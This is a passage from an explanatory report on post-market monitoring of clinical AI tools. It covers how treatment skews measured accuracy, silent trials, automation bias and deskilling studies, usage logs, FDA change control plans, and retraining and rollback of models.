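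An alert can also affect who gets tested. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after a circulatory alarm, compared with 60% at other times. Lactate is part of the hospital's definition of circulatory failure, so patients with an alarm may be more likely to have the outcome recorded. The researchers caution that staff may have ordered some of these tests because they had noticed the deterioration themselves, not because of the alarm.

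This problem is worse for sepsis, because the Sepsis-3 definition counts only patients who had a culture and antibiotics. If a false alert prompts a cautious doctor to order both, the alert can be counted as correct, which makes the tool look better than it is.

The vendor cannot see much of the rest, such as deaths at home that hospital C itself may never hear about. Noori and colleagues suggest recording the strength of each link between a prediction and an outcome, so that an analyst can tell a confirmed diagnosis from one that merely came after the alert.

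### How treatment changes measured accuracy

Suppose a tool watches 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. It flags 80 of those 100 and 120 others. Staff treat the flagged patients, and treatment prevents half of their deteriorations.

| | If nobody acted on the flags | When staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
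| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The 40 flagged patients whom treatment kept from deteriorating now count as false alarms. Only 60 patients deteriorated, and the tool had flagged 40 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. It flagged 200 patients in total, so its positive predictive value is 20%. Both figures fall further as treatment gets more effective. If treatment had prevented 90% of the deteriorations among flagged patients, measured sensitivity would be 29% and positive predictive value 4%.

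Measured accuracy can also improve when nurses get tired of the alerts and stop responding. Sensitivity then returns to 80% and positive predictive value to 40%, but the number of patients who deteriorate rises from 60 to 100. A vendor should therefore report the total number of deteriorations alongside the accuracy figures and ask whether staff still act on the alerts.

In practice, alerts probably prevent fewer than half of the cases they flag. After two San Diego hospitals turned on COMPOSER's alerts, deaths among sepsis patients were 17% lower than a statistical model had predicted. The study was not randomized, and the change was significant at only one of the hospitals. If alerts prevented 17% of the flagged cases in the example, measured sensitivity would fall from 80% to 77%, and positive predictive value would be 33%. A small hospital could not detect that drop in sensitivity in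 any reasonable time. For a small vendor, a broken data feed or selective testing will often distort the figures more than successful treatment does.

The effect is hard to see in CHARTwatch's results. Its positive predictive value for death or transfer to intensive care was 17% when the tool ran silently and 26% after it went live, the opposite of what the example predicts. The silent period included the first wave of COVID-19, so the patients in the two periods were different. An alert can also lead a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, which then counts as the predicted outcome.

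This problem mainly affects tools that predict future events. A bleed on a CT scan is there whatever the staff do next, so the triage company can compare its flags with the radiologists' reports without this correction.

Retraining on the altered data can harm patients. Suppose the tool gives each of the 200 flagged patients a score of 0.40, which is correct without treatment, and alerts staff above 0.30. In the new data, only 20% of such patients deteriorate, so the retrained model scores them 0.20 and the alerts stop. The 40 deteriorations that the alerts had been preventing then occur. The next retraining raises the score to 0.40 again, and the cycle repeats. Pou-Prom and colleagues regard this feedback as an unsolved problem for CHARTwatch. One idea they are exploring is substitute labels, which would still count high-risk patients who avoided a bad outcome as high-risk in the training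 data.

### Running silently before use

In a silent trial, the tool scores real patients in real time, but clinicians do not see the results. Its alerts cannot change the outcomes, so the trial measures how well the tool predicts what happens under ordinary care.

Silent trials are also very good at finding faults in data feeds. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 when it ran on new patients. The image format, the infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. *DEPLOYR*, which covers 12 models that predict laboratory results, reports AUROCs several points lower in silent use than on stored data, possibly because some values in the research database were not yet available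 at the moment of prediction. At St. Michael's, the silent period revealed a switch to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and unreliable connections to the medication records and nurses' notes. The team rescaled the troponin values and dropped the medication and nursing data without losing accuracy.

The main drawback of running a model silently is the time it takes. One hospital ran a COVID-19 X-ray model silently for a month and collected 375 exams, only 38 of them from patients who deteriorated, according to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes 69 exams from patients who deteriorate, so even in this busy period the hospital would have needed nearly two months. St. Michael's planned a four-month silent run and extended it by six months because of the pandemic.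 A start-up may earn nothing from a customer during a silent run.

Some people will object that it is wrong to generate a warning about a patient and hide it. In the example, 40 preventable deteriorations happen during a silent run of 1,000 patients. The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are right, and that patients receive the same care they would have had without the software. The kidney model supports this reply, since its first version was no better than chance at the new stage. The reply gets weaker as evidence accumulates, so a hospital should decide in advance when the silent period will end.

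Hospitals also have no common standard for vendors' silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee such tools, notes a lack of formal guidance and wide variation in how researchers conduct and report these trials. A vendor can call a two-week test with few cases a silent trial, so a buyer should ask how many confirmed cases it included.

A silent trial's performance figures also go out of date. Once the alerts go live, they prompt treatment that affects the outcomes, and a scanner or laboratory may change the following month.

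### Reading charts at random

Clinicians can also read the records of a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients and decide who had the condition. This corrects for selective recording better than any other method because it can find sick patients whom nobody coded as sick.

Reviewing the charts of unflagged patients takes many hours because misses are rare. In the example, 800 patients have no flag and 20 of them deteriorate. A reviewer who reads 200 of these charts at random would expect to find five misses, and the true sensitivity could then be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. Reading the 200 flagged charts as well brings the total to 400, or about 67 hours at ten minutes each. Sampling more heavily from patients who scored just below the threshold finds more misses per hour, but the analyst then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating sensitivity.

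Reviewers should not see the software's scores, because a doctor who knows it raised an alarm is more likely to find a reason for the alarm. Reviewers also have to guess whether a treated patient who recovered would otherwise have deteriorated. They can do this reasonably well for sepsis, because signs of infection stay in the chart, but less well for a fall or a cardiac arrest that never happened.

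The main ethical concern is privacy, since patients did not expect a software company to read their notes. Hospital clinicians can read the notes instead and send the vendor only the four counts in the table. The hospital then pays for the review, which takes staff time away from treating patients. Reviewing 50 charts each quarter takes about eight hours. A single quarter's review measures very little, but two years of reviews produce the same 400 charts.

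### Withholding some alerts

The most direct way to measure a live tool is to hide a random share of its alerts. For example, a tool might flag 200 patients, 40% of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. If the software withholds one alert in ten, 20 of them get ordinary care and about eight will deteriorate, which gives an estimate of that 40% risk. Comparing these 20 patients with the other 180 shows whether the alerts help at all, which chart review cannot do.

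Withholding alerts can harm patients. Estimating the 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 withheld alerts, which requires 4,600 patients if one in ten alerts is withheld. If the alerts work as well as in the example, about 18 people would deteriorate who would otherwise have been fine. If the alerts are for sepsis, some of those people could die.

Supporters of randomly withholding alerts can argue that most tools have no proof of benefit, and that an untested alert can also harm patients by leading to needless antibiotics or distracting nurses. On that view, random withholding is an ordinary clinical trial, like the Thai trial of a sepsis alert, and needs the same ethical review. A hospital can reduce the risk by withholding only the alerts closest to the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but the results then apply only to those patients. Withholding is hard to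 defend once a tool has been shown to save lives. A company with three customers would also need years to collect enough cases.

During an outage, no one chooses which patients miss alerts. CHARTwatch was down for 52.5 hours in 584 days, including planned maintenance. At 2.6 alerts a day, that is about six missed alerts, far too few to learn how patients fare without them.

### Causal adjustment

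Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that standard monitoring methods assume the analyst can observe the outcome the model predicts. Bayesian Health's TREWS, for example, estimates the risk of septic shock if a patient receives only standard care. Nobody can observe that outcome in a patient whom staff treated because of the alert. Statisticians can try to use the hospital's existing data to estimate what would have happened without the treatment.

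The simplest adjustment uses flagged patients whom staff did not treat. Suppose the nurses were busy and acted on 160 of the 200 flags, and 16 of the other 40 patients (40%) deteriorated. If these 40 resemble the rest, the analyst can apply their rate to all 200 and correctly estimate that 80 would deteriorate without treatment. This method doesn't require withholding alerts or having clinicians review charts.

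But if the nurses skipped those 40 because they looked well, and only eight deteriorated, applying that 20% rate to everyone gives 40 expected deteriorations. The adjusted positive predictive value is then 20%, the same misleading figure as before. More elaborate methods compare treated and untreated patients with similar ages, blood pressures and test results, but a nurse may have acted on a patient's color or manner, which are seldom recorded.

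The work requires a statistician and the hospital's records of who received which treatment and when, so a small vendor usually cannot do it alone. A company could also choose assumptions that make its product look better. Publishing the unadjusted counts and choosing the method before seeing the results would limit this. With only 40 untreated patients, even the favorable case is imprecise, because 16 deteriorations out of 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 57%.

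## Use outside the intended purpose and growing reliance

Accurate scores do not protect patients if staff use a tool for something its maker never tested. At hospital C, for example, emergency doctors assume a scan is normal if the tool does not flag it.

### What an authorized purpose covers

Every authorized device has an intended purpose, a statement of who should use it, on which patients and for which decision. The maker writes the statement, and the regulator or notified body reviews the evidence for it. FDA's summary for Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor compares its purpose with that of the Prenosis tool:

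| | Bayesian Health | Prenosis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Licensed health professionals | Licensed health professionals |
| Patients | All adults, from arrival or admission until they leave acute care | Adults whom a doctor suspects of having sepsis, with a blood culture ordered |
| Output | A flag, at any point in the stay | One score and a risk group |
| Role in the decision | Not the sole basis | Not the sole basis |
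| Not validated for | Children, maternity units, surgery in the past 90 minutes, unstabilized trauma | Intensive care, labor and delivery |

The last row is not part of the formal purpose statement. The stated purpose of Bayesian Health's tool covers a 30-year-old woman in labor, because she is an adult in acute care, but the company never validated the tool on maternity units. A hospital that copied the purpose statement into its settings would turn on the flags for her. Labor raises the heart rate and the white blood cell count, as sepsis often does, so false flags seem likely.

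The surgery exclusion is harder to apply. A patient is in the untested group 80 minutes after an operation but no longer in it 20 minutes later. Software can enforce that limit only if the record shows when the operation ended, and staff may enter the time late. No setting can enforce the "sole basis" condition, because it depends on how a nurse or doctor reached the decision.

Using a tool outside its intended purpose is not always wrong. US law generally leaves doctors free to use a legally sold device in ways its maker did not test, although the maker is not allowed to promote such use. A doctor may reasonably want to use a sepsis alert designed for adults on a 17-year-old the size of an adult. Using it on a toddler is much riskier, because a healthy toddler's heart rate would be alarming in an adult.

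### How use drifts away from the purpose

Hospital C began using a triage tool for diagnosis. In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, 10 of the 865 unflagged scans contained a bleed. At that rate, if the emergency doctors send home 25 patients a month because of an unflagged scan, three or four patients a year will leave with a bleed. The true number is probably lower, since doctors would send home patients who look well.

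Generalists can also end up using a tool meant for specialists. In a study of rare blood diseases, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain (*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*). The physicians who benefit most from such a tool may therefore be the least able to notice its errors.

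Doctors can come to treat recommendations from decision aids as orders, even when the software is excluded from device law. The exclusion depends on what the software is intended to do, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley's account of FDA's January 2026 guidance. A vendor therefore does not automatically gain monitoring duties if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reading it.

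Wellness apps may be used without any professional involved. Someone may write about suicide in the diary of a sleep or stress tracker, and only the company could notice. Many such apps are outside medical device rules, so those rules don't require the company to check for these messages. Open-ended chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale.

### Trials of wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment (*Automation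 Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

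*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. This casts doubt on an assumption behind the legal exclusion, that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so.

A larger experiment was more encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases and asked them to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.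 Always following the advice would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time.

Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose the treatment it recommended more often than those who did not, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. But when the advice was poor, many chose a similar option instead, such as a slightly different dose, and those choices were usually better. Suchi Saria, one of the researchers, founded Bayesian Health.

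These studies used written cases or stored images, and they planted errors far more often than a decent tool would make them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but did lead the pathologists to give the AI's advice more weight. A vendor can safely assume that some users will follow wrong advice, but no trial shows how many will do so on a night shift at a particular hospital.

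### Whether doctors lose skill

Reliance can also change what doctors do without the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

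Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before the software was introduced. The software appears to help only when the 25.3% is compared with the 22.4% they achieved without AI after its introduction.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centers did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Most of the decline came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The researchers acknowledge that unusually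 high rates tend to fall back at the next measurement, with or without AI.

Later work has not confirmed the finding. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Trainees improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but kept no significant gain afterward.

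Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The two studies also counted different things. The Polish doctors' rate of finding advanced adenomas did not change, so the growths they missed were probably small. A Norwegian measure that ignores polyps under 5 mm could fail to detect such a loss.

A Japanese hospital offers a closer comparison because its doctors used AI in half of the rooms and worked without it in the others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analyzed 4,712 matched patients over three years and found no decline in unaided detection. However, the doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

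Skill loss is therefore possible but unproven. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about it, but their worry doesn't show that it happens. A clinic that wanted to check for a drop like the Polish one would need about 820 unaided examinations before the software arrives and another 820 afterward. At 100 a month, each set would take about eight months.

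Reliance may also vary within a day. At a Montreal hospital, doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day and 39.9% of later ones, while their rate without AI stayed near 40% (*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*). Fatigue from repeated alerts is the likely cause of the decline, which a daily average would not show.

### What usage logs can show

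A vendor without access to patient outcomes can often still see how people use its software, but each usage pattern could have either an innocent or a worrying explanation.

| Signal | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Job role of the account that opens a result | Emergency doctors rely on a radiology tool | Staff share log-ins |
| Patient's age and ward | Use on untested groups | Adults in spare beds on a children's ward |
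| Use by hour | Reliance when no specialist is present | More emergencies at night |
| Time a result stays open | Staff accept results unread | Staff have learned to read them quickly |
| Override rate | Staff ignore good advice, or accept bad advice | The advice got worse, or better |

The override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject, looks like the most useful figure but is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients a month, and its override rate falls from 20% in January to 10% in December.

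| | January | December, better advice | December, less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong advice that doctors rejected | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Correct advice that doctors rejected | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The vendor sees the same 10% in both versions of December, though one has nearly three times as many wrong decisions as the other.

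A high override rate is no easier to interpret. In a study of ear images, the AI's recommendation differed from clinicians' first diagnosis in 499 cases. Clinicians rejected the recommendation in 104 of these, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 71 of the 104 (*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*). Professors rejected advice more often than trainees, but most of their rejections were also mistakes. In a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*).

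A simple accept-or-reject log also misses what Sivaraman and colleagues observed, because it would count a physician who improved a poor recommendation as having rejected it. Asking users does not reliably show a tool's influence either. In an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, how useful they said the AI's explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*).

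Comparing heavy and light users can also mislead. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians probably seek more help with harder cases, so heavy users may have worse results even if the tool helps them. It recommends periodically checking how clinicians perform without AI on comparable cases. A cheaper option for a small vendor is a yearly session in which clinicians judge 20 stored cases, a few of them with advice known to be wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a precise measurement, but if nobody rejects any of the wrong advice, clinicians may be relying on the tool too much.

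Hospital C's best check is to count how many patients go home each month before the radiologist's report and compare that with the months before it installed the tool. This requires no data from the software. A rise from three a month to 25 would be hard to explain except by reliance on the tool.

### Privacy limits on logging

A log of who opened which result, and for how long, contains data about patients and staff. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital give patient information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product for post-market surveillance without asking each patient, but does not require the hospital to do so. A vendor whose software is not a device cannot use this provision and depends on what its contract allows.

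European data protection law also covers staff, so a company needs a legal basis for recording how fast a named doctor dismisses alerts, and it should collect no more than it needs. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff behavior. Many doctors would object anyway, since a log showing they ignored a correct alert could be used in a lawsuit.

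Reporting only totals by job role solves most of this at a large hospital but works badly for small customers. In one of the mole company's practices with two doctors, the weekly override rate is almost a record of each doctor's own decisions. The company could combine data from several practices, but it would then miss a problem at any one of them.

### When a maker must act

A US company does not have to seek a new authorization just because it knows that doctors use its product outside the intended purpose. It may have to if it promotes that use, for example if a salesperson tells other hospitals that hospital C uses the software to clear patients for discharge, a purpose FDA never reviewed.

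The ordinary reporting duties apply when a tool causes harm, including through user error. The quality rules apply even when no one has been harmed. FDA's clearance letter to Bayesian Health lists preventive as well as corrective action among the company's obligations, so a company that learns of a dangerous habit among users should assess the risk before someone is hurt. Warning customers or changing the instructions may count as a reportable correction.

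The EU's MDR goes further by expecting makers to look for systematic misuse in their clinical follow-up. Its definition of an incident also includes use errors caused by a product's design and problems caused by inadequate instructions. If the worklist at hospital C doesn't distinguish scans the software cleared from scans it never received, the maker would struggle to blame doctors for confusing the two.

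If the brain-bleed company hears about hospital C's habit during a routine support call, it should record the call, ask the hospital whether any patient was harmed, and warn all three customers that an unflagged scan still needs a radiologist. A letter may not change the habits of doctors who have relied on the tool for a year. Adding "awaiting radiologist" beside every unflagged scan would probably work better, but the company must first assess whether that change to the product needs a new authorization.

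## Updates to a model after approval

When hospital A's new scanner makes small bleeds harder to detect, the obvious fix is to retrain the model on images from that scanner. The retrained model is different from the one FDA reviewed, so the brain-bleed company may need permission to release it. The company also needs evidence that the new version works at least as well as the old one at all three hospitals.

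### Locked, retrained, tuned and continuously learning models

AI clinical tools differ in how much of the model can change after a hospital buys it.

| Kind of model | What changes after sale | On the market |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Nothing, unless the company files a new application | Most authorized AI devices |
| Retrained now and then | The company tests a new version and sends it to every customer | Yes, in small numbers |
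| Tuned to each hospital | Each hospital runs its own version or threshold | Yes, including Epic's second sepsis model |
| Continuously learning | The software changes the model itself as data arrive | Few authorized devices, if any |

Makers generally lock their devices after authorization, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026), which proposes a system for managing model updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert et al., 2026) attributes this to cost in Europe, where an update can trigger a new assessment.

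A locked model is the easiest to monitor because every confirmed case since launch is evidence about the same model, but it can't adapt to a new scanner. A continuously learning model can, but it would change many times before a small hospital had collected enough confirmed bleeds to check its sensitivity once. It could also learn from a broken data feed before anyone noticed the fault.

### The predetermined change control plan

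A US company generally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets FDA authorize a plan for future changes along with the device. The company needs no new application for changes that follow the plan.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. The brain-bleed company's plan might contain:

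- Planned changes: retrain the same type of model every quarter, adding scans from scanners that the original study lacked.
- Test protocol: where the scans come from, how the company retrains, what score a new version must reach and how hospitals receive it.
- Impact assessment: what each change could improve or damage, and how the tests limit the risk. Images from new scanners could make the model worse on old ones, so the company would test both.

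FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans covers both manual and automatic updates. FDA authorizes a plan only as part of an application for the device itself, so a company with a product already on sale must submit a new application to add one.

Minor changes don't need a plan, and the company records them in its quality system. Changes that the plan doesn't describe, such as detecting strokes as well as bleeds, follow the ordinary rules. If the company makes a planned change but departs from the protocol, for example by releasing a version that missed the required score, it will probably need a new application, and the device generally becomes adulterated and misbranded under the law.

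FDA also counts it as a deviation if a company cannot follow its plan. A small vendor that promised to test every update on scans from one hospital could become unable to use its plan if that hospital withdrew, though it would not be in breach as long as it stopped updating. A plan also depends on the company controlling its model, which may not be the case if an outside supplier provides the model.

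### Which devices have a plan

The newest published count, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 through 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, or one in six, the highest share in any of the counts. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025. Those two years give 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The researchers probably used different definitions of a plan, since a public summary can mention one without describing it.

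*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, lists 86 AI devices authorized from April to June 2026, 12 of them with plans. Siemens has two of the plans, and ten other companies have one each, including Brainomix, whose product marks possible bleeding on head scans. Two of the 21 devices from six large imaging manufacturers had plans (10%), compared with ten of the 65 devices from all other companies (15%). The list doesn't give company sizes, and the other companies include Medtronic and Abbott. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience could generally get a plan. Smaller firms clearly can get one, but nobody has counted how many companies with 20 employees have done so.

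Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, cleared in April 2026, is one of the devices without a plan, according to Innolitics and 510k Database's *K250680 Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026). The company missed its sensitivity target in the clearance study, so it has good reason to improve the model, but any significant retraining will need a new application, and the first one took 420 days.

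Companies that change their own cleared product can often use a shorter application, the Special 510(k), as Lunit did to change its mammography model. In Innolitics' list, the median time from filing to decision was 29 days for Special 510(k)s and 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k)s. The shorter wait may partly explain why few companies use a plan. For a company that updates its model once a year, one short application may be less work than describing every change in advance. A company that retrains every quarter has more to gain from a plan.

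### IMVARIA's update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA in Berkeley, California, analyzes chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorized it in 2024 along with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), a team that includes IMVARIA staff, describe in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* how the company used the plan to release version 2, which adds the patient's age, sex and breathing test result as inputs.

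Both versions were run on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and version 2 found 37 (44.6%). Of the 217 other patients, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right on eight and version 1 on two.

The plan accepted a loss of up to ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. That is generous for a tool that finds 41% of cases, because it would have allowed a true fall to 32%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, far from the limit, so version 2 is very unlikely to be much less sensitive, though it may not be more sensitive either.

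The 300 patients were the same ones whose data had supported version 1's authorization, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new external validation. Reusing the data once is a small weakness.

The update also added a way for the tool to fail. When the breathing test is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients, the software uses version 1. If a hospital's feed of test results broke, the software would score every patient with version 1 without anyone noticing. The company can detect this by counting how many patients each version scores.

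### Quarterly retraining with one test set

Suppose the brain-bleed company has a plan and retrains every quarter. Its fixed test set has 200 scans with a bleed and 800 without, and the authorized model catches 180 of the 200 bleeds (90%). The acceptance margin is three percentage points, so a new version must catch at least 174 to pass. A similar rule covers false flags.

| True sensitivity of new versions | Chance that one version passes | Chance that at least one of five passes |
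|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 85% | 25% | 76% |
| 80% | Under 1% | About 3% |

The rule stops most bad updates if engineers test one version a quarter. But they often train several versions with different settings. If they run five on the test set and release the best, a drop in sensitivity to 85% will probably get through. After a year they will have tested 20 versions. If all 20 have a true sensitivity of 85%, the best will catch about 179 of the 200 bleeds in the test set by luck. It will look as good as the original but miss 50% more bleeds in use.

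These figures assume that the versions' results are independent, but versions trained on similar scans make many of the same mistakes, so luck would help less. However, if engineers study the missed scans and adjust the next version to catch them, its score on the test set will rise more than its accuracy in hospitals.

The company can avoid most of this by choosing between versions on a separate set of scans and running only the best one on the test set. It should also log every run and replace the test scans from time to time. Replacing them is hard for a small vendor. If each of its three hospitals sees six bleeds a month, collecting 200 new ones takes 11 months. FDA also says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If the company therefore keeps hospital C out of training and collects test scans only there, reaching 200 bleeds takes 33 months. Buying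 scans from elsewhere would be faster, but they may not resemble its customers' scans.

The company should also compare each version with the original model. If it compares each version only with the previous one, four successive three-point drops would all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 78% in a year.

Afdideh and colleagues tested a fixed comparison of this kind by repeatedly retraining a sepsis model and scoring it on the same 4,067 patients. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723. A later version scored 0.702, which was above the minimum of 0.66, but the system sent it for human review because it was more than 0.015 below the first. The thresholds were illustrative. When the researchers added badly corrupted records to the training data, sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the system rejected the model, although its AUROC was still 0.912. An acceptance rule based on AUROC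 could have accepted that model.

### Rolling back

A new version can pass the test and still do worse in hospitals. For the first quarter, the company can keep the old version running in the background on the same scans, without showing its results to radiologists. The hospitals then need to check only the scans on which the two versions disagree. If that is about 3% of scans, as it was for Fibresolve's two versions, three hospitals with 900 scans a month between them would look up about 30 reports a month.

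The rollback rule might be to restore the old version if the new one has missed three more bleeds than the old one would have. Suppose the true sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%. Over a quarter with 54 bleeds, the new version would miss an average of 2.7 more, so the rule would trigger only about half the time before the next update. A company this small may never notice a moderately bad update, though it can quickly reverse a disastrous one.

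Restoring the old version also helps only if it still works. In one of Afdideh and colleagues' simulated cases, the new model and the one in use both failed. At hospital A, the old version misses bleeds on the new scanner. The plan therefore needs another option, such as turning off the flags and telling the hospital why.

### A version for each hospital

Tuning the model to each hospital can adjust for a local scanner or an unusual mix of patients. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at four health systems to catch the same share of cases. But tuning multiplies the monitoring work. If the brain-bleed company retrains separately for three hospitals every quarter, it releases 12 versions a year, and each needs its own tests and rollback.

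The company can also no longer pool bleeds across hospitals, because each hospital's bleeds count toward a different model. If hospital B reports a fault in its model, the other hospitals' models might or might not have the same fault. The company could test every local version on the shared set of 200 bleeds, which would show whether tuning had damaged the model in general but not whether each version worked at its own hospital.

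A cheaper compromise is to run the same model everywhere and adjust only the threshold. Either way, the company should store the model version and threshold with every score so it can tell later which model produced an error.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

An update can raise average accuracy and still harm a group of patients. Suppose 40 of the 200 bleeds in the test set are in patients under 50.

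| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and over (160 bleeds) | 144 caught (90%) | 154 caught (96%) |
| Under 50 (40 bleeds) | 36 caught (90%) | 30 caught (75%) |
| All patients | 180 caught (90%) | 184 caught (92%) |

The new version passes easily. A three-point margin for patients under 50 would have blocked it, but with only 40 bleeds that test would also reject an equally good version about one time in five. If the company ran ten such tests on groups of that size, it would reject nearly every update. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues treated their subgroup results for Fibresolve as exploratory. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases in patients with near-normal lung function, so the update did not improve detection in the group where the tool was weakest.

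An update can also make what clinicians have learned about a tool outdated. Suppose radiologists know that the old version tends to miss small bleeds near the base of the skull, and they look there carefully. The new version may miss fewer bleeds overall but miss some in places that they have stopped checking. Testing the software alone can't detect this problem. The company can use the list of scans on which the two versions disagree to identify which kinds of scan are affected, and warn radiologists before the release.

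FDA recommends telling users about updates that affect how they use the device. Among the devices with a notification plan that Dabek and colleagues counted, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% used a notice in the software and 30% used direct messages. Many used more than one method. A radiologist on a night shift is much more likely to see a notice in the worklist than a revised manual.

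### Planned changes in European law

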